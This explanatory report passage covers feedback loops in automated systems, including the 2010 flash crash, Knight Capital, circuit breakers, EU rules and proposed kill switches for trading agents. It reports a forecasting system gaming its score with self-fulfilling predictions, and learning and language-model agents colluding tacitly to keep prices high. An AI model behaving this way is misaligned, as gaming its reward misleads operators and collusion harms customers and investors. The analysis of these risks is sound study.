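| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.050 |

The system gets its lowest penalty by announcing that the bank will certainly fail, which raises the probability of failure from 15% to 95%. A system trained on this penalty could learn to make such forecasts simply because they score well.

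Counting only the first term would remove the reward for making the outcome certain. The operator could estimate that term by grouping similar forecasts and comparing them with how often the events happened. The best forecast would then be 75%, which matches the probability of failure it produces. Even a perfectly accurate forecast like this can do a lot of harm, because the bank would be five times as likely to fail as it would have been without a forecast.

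A better rule is to withhold a random share of forecasts and score only those. Nobody can react to a forecast they never see, so the probability of failure in these cases is 15%, and the system gets its best expected score by reporting 15%. This works only if the system can't tell which forecasts will be withheld, and if earlier published forecasts don't affect the withheld cases.

The method makes training slower and the forecasts harder to use. If the operator withholds 1% of 10,000 forecasts, only 100 help to train the system. The system also learns to predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. When it publishes a 15% probability of failure, customers react and the probability becomes 27%, so readers need to know that the published figure leaves out their response.

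## Several automated systems in one market

When an automated system trades or sets prices, its environment often contains other automated systems. A feedback loop can then run through all of them, even if each one works as its owner intended.

Suppose two booksellers use pricing programs for the same rare book. The first always charges 1% less than the second, to be the cheapest. The second has better reviews and always charges 25% more than the first. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but each round of updates multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24. A $20 book costs about $168 after 10 rounds and $1,420 after 20.

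When automated systems respond to one another in a ring, the loop gain is the product of their responses. When many systems respond to the same price, their gains add up. Suppose 100 funds each sell a little of a share whenever its price falls, and each fund's sales after a 1% fall lower the price by a further 0.009%. One such fund alone would multiply the original fall by 1.009, which is too little to notice. Together the funds have a loop gain of 0.9 and multiply the fall by 10, so a fund that tests its rule in a market without the other 99 will wrongly conclude that the rule is harmless.

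### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4% from the previous day's close, fell another 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. It begins with an order to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. Financial Planning's *Algorithm Set Off Flash Crash* values the order at about $4.1 billion and names the seller as the fund manager Waddell & Reed, which wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held.

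A program carried out the sale. Its target was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the report as quoted by Mother Jones (2010). Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold a position for long.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling, and high-frequency traders and others buy |
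| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell too, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
| About 2:45 | The program has sold some 35,000 contracts, and the price is down more than 5% |

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report's description of those 14 seconds as a "hot potato" effect, in which traders rapidly passed the same contracts back and forth. Each pass added to the trading volume, and the selling program sold more as volume rose, which gave those traders more contracts to pass on.

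As a rough calculation, suppose each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times within a minute, including the first sale. One extra contract then adds *k* to the volume, and the program sells 0.09*k* more contracts in the next minute, so the loop gain is 0.09*k*. If a long-term investor buys the contract and keeps it, the gain is only 0.09. If the contract changes hands six times, the gain is 0.54 and the program sells about 2.2 times as much as it otherwise would. If it changes hands more than 11 times, the gain exceeds 1 and sales grow every minute until something else stops them.

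The program's designers had treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but much of the volume came from traders who didn't want to keep what they bought. According to the regulators' report, the same seller had once sold a position of similar size using programs that considered price and time, along with some manual trading. That time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

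The fall spread because other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, which briefly erased $1 trillion in market value. According to the executive summary reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), some individual shares and funds fell by as much as 15%.

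CME, which runs the futures exchange, disputed this account, as Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported at the time. CME said the order was a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while it ran. The second figure is a poor defence, because the program's rule kept its share near 9% however fast it sold. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and said these had contributed to the crash.

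The role of the high-frequency traders is also in dispute. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used records of individual transactions and found that these traders didn't change how they traded when prices fell. A 2014 version of the paper concludes that they didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. This fits a loop in which no single part malfunctioned. But the crash happened only once, so the records can't show how far prices would have fallen if the program had sold more slowly.

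### High prices without an agreement

The programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. Programs that learn by trial and error can also learn to compete less hard when that earns them more. Calvano and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programs reliably learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating.

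Suppose two shops each earn $100 a day when both charge a high price and $60 when both charge a low one. If only one shop cuts its price, it earns $130 that day. But if the other shop matches the cut the next day, the first earns $60 instead of $100, and this $40 loss is more than the $30 it gained. A program that can see yesterday's prices can learn from experience that such a cut loses money overall. Nobody has to program it to collude, and its code needn't refer to the other shop.

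Traders can gain in a similar way by buying less. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated speculators who had private information and learned to trade on it. The speculators earned profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent".

Suppose price impact is linear, as it was earlier. Two speculators know a share is worth $1 more than its price, and each unit they buy raises the price of all their purchases by 50 cents.

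| Units bought | Profit of the first | Profit of the second | Rise in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅔ each (competition) | $0.222 | $0.222 | $0.67 |
| ½ each (restraint) | $0.250 | $0.250 | $0.50 |
| ¾ by the first, ½ by the second | $0.281 | $0.188 | $0.63 |

While both speculators hold back, either could gain about 3 cents once by buying ¾ of a unit. If both then competed for two rounds, it would lose nearly 6 cents. Neither can see the other's order, but both can tell from a price rise of more than 50 cents that somebody bought too much. Their restraint also hurts other investors, because the price reflects only half of the good news instead of two-thirds.

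When prices are noisy, speculators can't detect a large order this way. Goldstein (2026) explains in a presentation to the European Central Bank's annual forum that collusive profits can still arise from a fault in learning. Large orders produce large random losses, so a program may permanently stop placing them after a run of bad luck, much as the mail filter blocked good senders after one piece of spam. If all the speculators do this, they trade too little, and each earns more than it would under competition. Goldstein calls this route "artificial stupidity" and the one that relies on retaliation "artificial intelligence". Both make prices less informative and shares harder to trade.

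In October 2026, Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* presented newer work by Goldstein and Dou on speculators that plan ahead. The underlying paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, adds trend-chasers, investors who buy after prices rise. Suppose a share is worth $100. The speculators buy together and push the price to $101, the trend-chasers then push it to $101.60, and the speculators sell, lowering it to $100.60. The speculators bought at an average of $100.50 and sold at an average of $101.10. Without the trend-chasers, they would have bought and sold at the same average price and made nothing. The trend-chasers paid an average of $101.30 for shares now priced at $100.60, and if they also sell after prices fall, the price drops further.

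A program that learns only from its immediate reward is unlikely to find this strategy. The model also assumes that traders who might bet against the bubble have limited money, and that trend-chasers keep chasing trends. It therefore shows how planning could make a market more fragile, but it isn't evidence that any trading firm's software does this.

One objection to most of these experiments is that the programs train for unrealistically long. Anand and colleagues trained similar Q-learning programs for 500,000 rounds, and each program chose at random in about 100,000 of them. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need almost 1,400 years to complete that many rounds. A trading program that acted every second would need about six days, so the objection is much weaker for fast markets. A shop could train its program in a simulator first, but the program would learn to deal with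 simulated competitors.

The other objection is that the opponents are too simple, often copies of one algorithm that all learn at once. A real competitor might be a person, a program with a fixed low price, or a new company attracted by the high prices, and any of these could make restraint unprofitable. Language models may weaken the objection about training time, because they start with much general knowledge. Anand and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Fish and colleagues in which pricing agents built on language models also learned to collude.

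### Investors that flee together and investors that disagree

Coordination can also hurt the systems that coordinate. *Ex Machina*, which the European Central Bank published as a working paper, simulates a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom can withdraw early. An investor who withdraws gets 1. An investor who stays gets

2*θ* × (50 − 1.25*W*)/(50 − *W*)

where *θ*, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments and *W* is the number of investors who withdraw. The 1.25 is there because the fund must sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1. With *θ* at 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else withdraws, 1.00 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 do. Each investor should therefore do what it expects most of the others to do. Below a *θ* of 0.5 withdrawing is always best, and above about 0.77 staying is.

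Anand and colleagues compared Q-learning investors with 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1, a language model. The Q-learning investors all withdrew when *θ* was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. When *θ* was between 0.5 and 0.77, some copies of R1 withdrew and others stayed, even though they all had the same instructions. In their written reasoning, some copies expected the others to choose the best outcome for everyone, and some prepared for the worst case.

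The researchers then changed the fund to return 2 with probability *θ* and nothing otherwise, which left the average payment unchanged. The language models behaved as before, but the Q-learning investors now withdrew even when *θ* was about 0.8, where staying was best whatever the others did.

This happens because of the learning rule, which sets each new estimate to 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest payment. At a *θ* of 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if everyone stays. After five defaults in a row, the estimate falls to 1.6 × 0.9⁵, or 0.94, which is less than the certain payment of 1. The chance of five defaults in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but training lasts for hundreds of thousands of rounds. After such a run, the investor withdraws and sees what staying would have paid only when it makes a random choice, which it does less and less often. Each withdrawal also lowers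 the payment to those who stay, which can lead them to withdraw too.

Slower learning delayed this collapse but didn't remove its cause. Smaller losses helped more. When a failed fund returned 0.75 instead of nothing, with the same average payment, the point at which investors stopped withdrawing fell by about 0.2. Anand and colleagues contrast this "lose-lose" result with the pricing experiments, where coordination benefits the programs, in their summary for the central bank, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026).

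The language models agreed more when each received a slightly different private estimate of *θ*. In that case, they all reasoned that investors would withdraw if their estimates were below some threshold, and their decisions closely matched the theory. They had disagreed earlier because they had no basis for predicting one another.

The comparison is between one simple learning algorithm and one language model that made a single decision and didn't learn from experience. The task's wording also mattered, since the models withdrew less often when the instructions didn't mention a fund. Anand and colleagues leave mixed groups of learning programs and language models for future work, although a real market would probably contain both.

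### Advisers built on the same models

Copies of one model can make different predictions about what other traders will do and still make similar errors in valuing a share. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated language-model traders in a market with a single asset. Two highly capable models from different companies made errors that were more alike than those of two weaker models from the same company. Using models from several providers may therefore give less protection against shared errors than it appears to.

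*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) models a market in which AI advisers manage many people's savings. Each adviser forms an opinion of 20 US shares, adjusts the client's portfolio and runs automatic risk checks. Half of the advisers cut their clients' holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve those holdings after a 15% loss. Prices respond to the advisers' orders roughly according to the square-root law.

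Kohli first calculates how many independent investors would produce as much variation in average opinion as the advisers do. For a very large number of clients, the answer is

1 / [(1 − *h*)(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*H*)]

Here *h* is the share of the variation in opinions that comes from clients' own circumstances, *ρ* is the share of the rest that all models have in common, and *H* is the sum of the providers' squared market shares. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which makes *H* 0.66. With *h* at 0.4 and *ρ* at 0.48, millions of clients are equivalent to 2.0 independent investors. An unlimited number of providers with equal market shares would raise this to 3.5.

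Yet concentration didn't make market-wide selling worse in the simulation. An adviser usually sells one share to buy another, so even when all advisers favour the same shares, they mostly move money between shares. The whole market falls when advisers cut their total holdings at the same time, and the automatic risk checks cause this whichever model the advisers use. Replacing the current providers with ten equal ones changed the size of the worst five-day falls by 0.2%, give or take 5%. Giving clients different risk thresholds reduced these falls by 52%, and spreading each sale over five days reduced them by 24%.

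Concentration mattered much more when a provider failed. Kohli gave some advisers falsely pessimistic news for five days and measured how far their reaction pushed the market down:

| Who received the false news | Share of advisers | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal providers | 10% | 0.19% |
| The largest provider to businesses | 40% | 0.67% |
| The largest provider to consumers | 80% | 1.05% |
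| Every provider | 100% | 1.22% |

Kohli also concludes that concentration crowds clients into the same shares, but the evidence for this is weaker. Among advisers with strong opinions, switching to ten equal providers reduced the price distortions between shares by only 5%, give or take 3%, and with ordinary opinions the effect was too small to detect.

Advisers may sell at the same time because they are all reacting to the same outside event, even without a strong feedback loop between them. In a deliberately severe version of the model, every adviser used the risk checks and price impact was proportional to order size, but the estimated loop gain reached only 0.06. Most of the selling in that version therefore came from advisers reacting to the same event, and relatively little came from sales that triggered more sales.

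Kohli also added the advisers to records of past crises. If they had managed 10% of the market, the 2020 fall would have been 8.6 percentage points deeper, but the 2008 fall would have been 1.5 points shallower, because the advisers sold early and bought again before the bottom. These figures have the usual weakness of replay. The advisers were also simple rules rather than language models, and Kohli acknowledges that large-scale data on real AI advisers' trading don't yet exist.

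### Warnings from the Bank of England

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the whole UK financial system. Jonathan Hall, one of its external members, discussed how trading firms' AI models might create such threats in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024). In October 2025 he told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI at that time, as *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reported. According to CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, the committee found in April 2026 that financial firms weren't yet using generative AI or AI agents in a way that would endanger the system, but expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly.

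That month the Bank also rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was running scenarios and simulations, with a focus on whether AI agents would trade as a herd. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, warned in her speech *Agents of change* (2026) that agents could amplify volatility and that existing rules weren't written for them, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. In November, Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reported Hall's warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and make it harder to buy and sell.

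These warnings are about what agents could do, and nobody has documented a financial crisis caused by learning programs or language-model agents trading together. The historical cases involve simpler rules. In October 1987, investors managed $60–90 billion of shares with formulas that called for selling as prices fell, and in August 2007, funds with similar computer-chosen positions sold them at the same time. These episodes and the 2010 crash are good evidence that automated selling can reinforce a fall in prices, but they don't show that today's agents would behave the same way.

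The lack of a crisis is only modestly reassuring, because few large firms may have given agents much control over trading. Small traders are harder to observe. In CNA's commentary, a hydrologist who built his own trading program objects that the Bank monitors regulated firms and not people like him. He repeats reports that 14 of the 20 most profitable accounts on the betting market Polymarket are bots. If correct, these reports show that bots trade profitably there, but not that they make similar trades at the same time.

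Better evidence would require data from many firms at once. Kohli suggests that each trading platform scale its clients' daily orders to a standard deviation of 1, add them up and share only the total. For a million independent clients, the total across platforms would typically be about 1,000 units above or below zero. If they traded like only two independent investors, it would be about 700,000. Platforms could therefore add enough random noise to hide any one client's orders without hiding this difference. A regulator could then tell whether clients trade together, but would need random variation in their orders, such as short delays for some clients, to find out whether their trades trigger one another. People who run their own bots would be missing from the total unless their exchanges reported their orders too.

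## Limits, stops and legal duties for systems in a loop

An operator who finds a harmful feedback loop has to correct it using old information. For example, a cardholder may take two months to report fraud, and by then the thieves may have changed their methods. The figures may also not yet show the effects of the operator's earlier corrections.

### Corrections that overshoot

Suppose a bank aims to keep the fraud its filter misses at about $1 million a month, because a stricter filter would block too many honest customers. Missed fraud has been $1.1 million a month. Each month the bank adjusts the filter to remove all of the excess shown in its latest complete figures, which are two months old.

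| Month | Fraud if the bank corrects the whole excess | Fraud if it corrects a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.10m | $1.10m |
| 1 | $1.00m | $1.08m |
| 2 | $0.90m | $1.06m |
| 3 | $0.80m | $1.04m |
| 4 | $0.80m | $1.02m |
| 6 | $1.10m | $1.00m |
| 8 | $1.40m | $1.00m |

The first correction was exactly right, but the bank made it three times before the result appeared in its figures. It then loosened the filter for too long, and the swings keep growing.

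If *x*(*t*) is the excess in month *t*, the bank corrects a share *k* of it, and the figures are *d* months old, then

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* × *x*(*t* − *d*)

The swings die out only if *k* is below 2 sin(π/(4*d* + 2)). That limit is 1 when the figures are one month old, 0.62 at two months and 0.24 at six, so an operator with slow data has to make small corrections. The bank could also subtract the expected effect of corrections it has already made. This allows faster control, but only if the bank knows how strongly fraud responds to the filter.

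### Limiting what a system can do

A cap limits the damage a system can do before somebody notices. If a filter can block at most 1,000 payments an hour without approval, and staff need three hours to respond to an alarm, a fault can cause at most 3,000 wrong blocks. But the cap also applies during a real attack, so if thieves attempt 5,000 payments in an hour, the bank has to let 4,000 through or hold them for review. A cap on the size of each action isn't enough by itself, since a faulty program can take many small ones.

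Operators can also change the model more slowly by moving only part of the way to each newly trained version. For a model with a single parameter, moving a share *k* of the way changes a loop gain of *g* to

1 − *k*(1 − *g*)

Moving halfway changes a gain of −1.2, like that of the unstable trader described earlier, to −0.1, and the swings disappear almost at once. It only lowers a gain of 1.2 to 1.1, and no positive share brings that gain below 1. Partial updates therefore help when a system overshoots, but they only slow the growth of errors that reinforce themselves. They also make the model slower to follow changes it did not cause.

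A staged release limits how many people a fault can affect, but rare faults then take longer to appear. In a system that handles a million payments a day, a fault that affects one payment in 100,000 will appear about ten times a day if the new version handles every payment, but only about once every ten days if it handles 1% of them.

Keeping rejected cases makes some mistakes reversible. An operator that stores blocked messages can run a corrected filter over them and deliver the legitimate ones, although some may arrive too late to be useful. The stored mail costs money to keep and is a target for thieves, and it may contain private information that the operator has no right to hold for long.

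Alarms should depend on outcomes, because a faulty model's own scores can look normal. A filter that has wrongly learned to block charities will do so with high confidence. Complaints and successful appeals are better signals, but they are noisy. If a filter normally gets 200 appeals a week, that number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 14. An alarm set at 242 would give few false warnings, but in any one week it would have only about a 7% chance of detecting a fault that adds 20 appeals. Over eight weeks the fault adds 160 appeals, which is four standard deviations of the eight-week total, so an alarm that adds up small weekly excesses detects it much sooner.

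### Stopping and going back

An automatic halt acts faster than people can, but the operator must decide beforehand what happens when the system is off. A bank that switches off its fraud filter must accept every payment, refuse every payment or use simpler rules. False alarms also cause disruption, and after several, an operator may be tempted to disable the halt.

Restoring an old model doesn't restore the old environment. Suppose a bank's new fraud filter blocks ticket sellers so often that 400 of them move to another bank. The operator reinstalls the old filter, and 5% of those still missing return each month. After a year, 216 are still gone. Thieves also remember what they learned about the new filter, and the old model may not have been trained on the tactics they now use. An operator who wants to be able to undo a change should save the training data and any notes an agent has stored,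 as well as the model, though these backups can't restore anything outside the operator's own computers.

A trader has the same difficulty with its positions. Suppose a faulty program buys $40 million of the share from the earlier worked example, which has 2% daily volatility and $1 billion of trading a day. By the square-root law, the purchase raises the price by 0.4%, and the program pays an average of 0.27% more than the starting price. Selling everything pushes the price down again, so the trader loses about $53,000 if it sells while the price is still raised, or about $213,000 if the impact of the purchase has faded by then. Waiting is also risky, because an ordinary day's price movement would gain or lose the trader about $800,000.

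### Why a well-controlled system teaches its operator little

A good thermostat keeps a room at 20°C whatever the weather. Someone who looked only at the room's temperature and the heater's power would see the power vary widely from day to day while the temperature stayed the same, and might conclude that the heater doesn't affect the temperature.

The same thing can happen with a fraud filter. Let *y* be the excess fraud in a group of shops this week and *u* the extra strictness the bank applies there. Next week's excess is

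*ay* − *bu* + random variation

where *a* is the share of the excess that would persist without action and *b* is the effect of strictness. If the bank always sets *u* equal to *y*, next week's excess is (*a* − *b*)*y* plus the random variation. The records then reveal only the difference between *a* and *b*. If fraud halves each week, perhaps it would have persisted and the filter removed half of it (*a* = 1, *b* = 0.5). But perhaps it would have halved anyway and the filter had no effect (*a* = 0.5, *b* = 0). More data of the same kind can't settle the question, and a bank that guesses wrong may switch off a filter that works.

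The bank can estimate *b* by adding a small random number to *u* each week and checking how next week's fraud responds, much as in the noise test for finding loops. Suppose there are 250 groups of shops, the random variation in fraud has a standard deviation of 1 and the added noise has one of 0.2. After ten weeks, or 2,500 observations, the standard error of *b* is 1/(0.2 × √2,500), or 0.1, small enough to distinguish 0.5 from 0. If *b* is 0.5, the noise raises the variance of fraud by only 1%.

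Control engineers call a disturbance persistently exciting if it keeps varying in enough ways for them to estimate every unknown quantity in the model. A bank that always changes its threshold and its fees together can't separate their effects, however much it varies them. The disturbances must also continue, because last year's estimate may no longer hold once thieves have adapted.

Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet engineer, named the wider problem dual control around 1960. Every action both steers the system and produces information about it, and the best action for one purpose is seldom the best for the other. A controller that treats its estimates as certain can get stuck with a wrong one, as the mail filter did when it permanently blocked good senders. An ideal controller would calculate in advance what information each possible action might produce, but this is feasible only for very small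 problems. In practice, engineers add larger disturbances when the estimates are uncertain and reduce the disturbances as the estimates improve. Disturbances within a safe range reveal little about actions outside it, so an operator should lift a cap gradually.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker whose automated systems handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an SEC order, makes Knight's failure the best-documented example of a firm losing control of its own trading orders. Knight accepted the SEC order without admitting or denying the findings. The software followed fixed rules and didn't learn, so the case is evidence about limits and stops rather than training.

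The fault was in a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router had an old function, Power Peg, that originally counted the shares bought so far and stopped when an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere in the software and didn't retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on 1 August. The code reused a switch that formerly turned on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Knight installed the code in stages over several days, but this couldn't reveal the fault because customers weren't yet sending the orders that used the switch.

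From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders without counting what it had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't send the router this feedback, which should have stopped the trading.

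In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million. Its trading also moved prices. In 37 stocks, it accounted for more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%.

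Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where these positions accumulated, but no automatic control enforced it. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so an enforced limit could have stopped the trading almost immediately. Instead, Knight relied on people watching a monitor that didn't show the limits, gave no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened, but had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router.

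Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, because they assumed the previous version was safe. This made things worse, since incoming orders that used the reused switch then activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the US market access rule (SEC, 2013).

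### Halting a whole market

If the trouble comes from many firms at once, no single firm can stop it, so exchanges also have rules that halt all trading after a large fall. The pause is meant to give buyers time to notice that prices are low. But the prospect of a halt can also speed up selling, which economists call the magnet effect. An investor who needs cash today and sees the market down 6%, with a halt due at 7%, has a reason to sell immediately, and that sale brings the halt closer.

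China's experience in January 2016 fits this account. New rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On both 4 and 7 January, the market reached the first limit, reopened and reached the second within minutes. The limits were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had little time to sell. The authorities suspended the rules after four trading days.

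In the United States, the first limit is a 7% fall in the S&P 500 and the second is a 13% fall. Trading stopped for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020 when the index reached the first limit, but it never reached the second. The index still closed below its level at the halt on three of those days, including 16 March, when it fell 12% over the day. The pauses may have prevented larger falls, but they didn't end the selling.

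The most encouraging case comes from the crash of May 2010, when an automatic safeguard paused trading in the main futures contract for five seconds. The contract's price began to recover soon after trading resumed, but many individual shares kept falling because the pause didn't cover them.

Nobody knows what prices would have done without these halts, so we can't tell from the evidence whether halts calm markets in general. The evidence does suggest that closely spaced limits are a mistake. Automated traders might strengthen the magnet effect, because a program can calculate how far the price is from a published limit and react in milliseconds. But we don't yet have good evidence on how learning programs behave near a limit.

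### Feedback loops in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is unusual in mentioning feedback loops by name. Under Article 15(4), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must prevent biased outputs from affecting the system's later inputs, or reduce that risk as far as possible. They must also take suitable measures against any such loops that remain. The same paragraph requires all high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this.

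These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

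Many systems in a loop fall outside the article. The Act's list excludes fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring and doesn't include trading programs or spam filters. The article doesn't specify whether a model "continues to learn" if engineers retrain it every month and install the new version by hand. The sentence on feedback loops doesn't cover a hospital model that never changes, even though such a model can alter the records that doctors later rely on.

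Developers must also monitor high-risk systems after release and report serious incidents. A recital, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes this monitoring as a way to deal with risks from systems that keep learning. But Article 15(4) doesn't set an acceptable loop gain, provide a test for a loop, or require anyone to find out what happened to rejected cases.

### Rules for automated trading

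The US SEC's 2010 market access rule applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges. They must have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, look wrong in price or size, or duplicate earlier orders. They must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them. The rule also covers orders from a broker's customers, so it offers some protection against an amateur's faulty trading bot.

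The main EU law on algorithmic trading is a directive called MiFID II. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains that trading counts as algorithmic if a computer automatically determines individual parameters of an order, but not if it only routes the order to an exchange. A language-model agent that chooses how many shares to buy would therefore count. Detailed rules require firms to limit the size and number of orders, test algorithms before use and have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders, though cancelling orders doesn't close the positions a firm already holds. Firms must also ensure that a strategy switches off automatically after a set number of repeated executions and stays off until a member of staff turns it on again, which would have been useful at Knight.

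On 26 February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a briefing to make national supervision of algorithmic trading more consistent. It covers governance, testing, outsourcing and controls on orders before they reach the market, and touches on AI. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the briefing isn't binding, and firms that depart from it don't have to explain why.

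Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* says ESMA's guidance on order controls draws on a review that followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic shares, and covers hard and soft blocks. A hard block refuses an order, while a soft block gives a warning that the trader can override. In the 2022 crash, according to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the trader overrode a warning about the rest, and the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

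These rules mostly let firms set their own numerical limits. They don't require a trader to measure its market impact with random orders, or to check whether its model has learned from price changes it caused. They also apply to each firm separately, so funds whose selling rules are harmless on their own can all comply and still deepen a crash together.

### An emergency stop for trading agents

The Bank of England is studying whether AI agents need an additional, market-wide safeguard. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden said that expecting a person to approve every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic". She asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* described such switches as "under consideration", which is accurate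 but could suggest a firmer plan than the speech contained. She presented them as a subject for research, along with building public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

*Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported in September that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, wanted a kill switch before new rules arrive. The term could mean switching off one firm's agent, cutting off a model that many firms use or stopping all trading, and each would need different powers.

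The Bank of England's research is still at the simulation stage. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that Project Logos, run jointly with the Bank for International Settlements, uses AI agents as portfolio managers in artificial markets. In an October survey of financial firms, 46% of those that answered in full said they used agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee thinks the use of agents in critical functions is limited, and wants safeguards to increase as agents gain authority. The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to control agents, whether singly or in groups.

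Anyone designing such a stop would have to decide what triggers it, who can override it and how to identify AI agents' orders. Stopping only the agents may also be a mistake, because if they are doing much of the buying as well as the selling, switching them off removes buyers when they are most needed.
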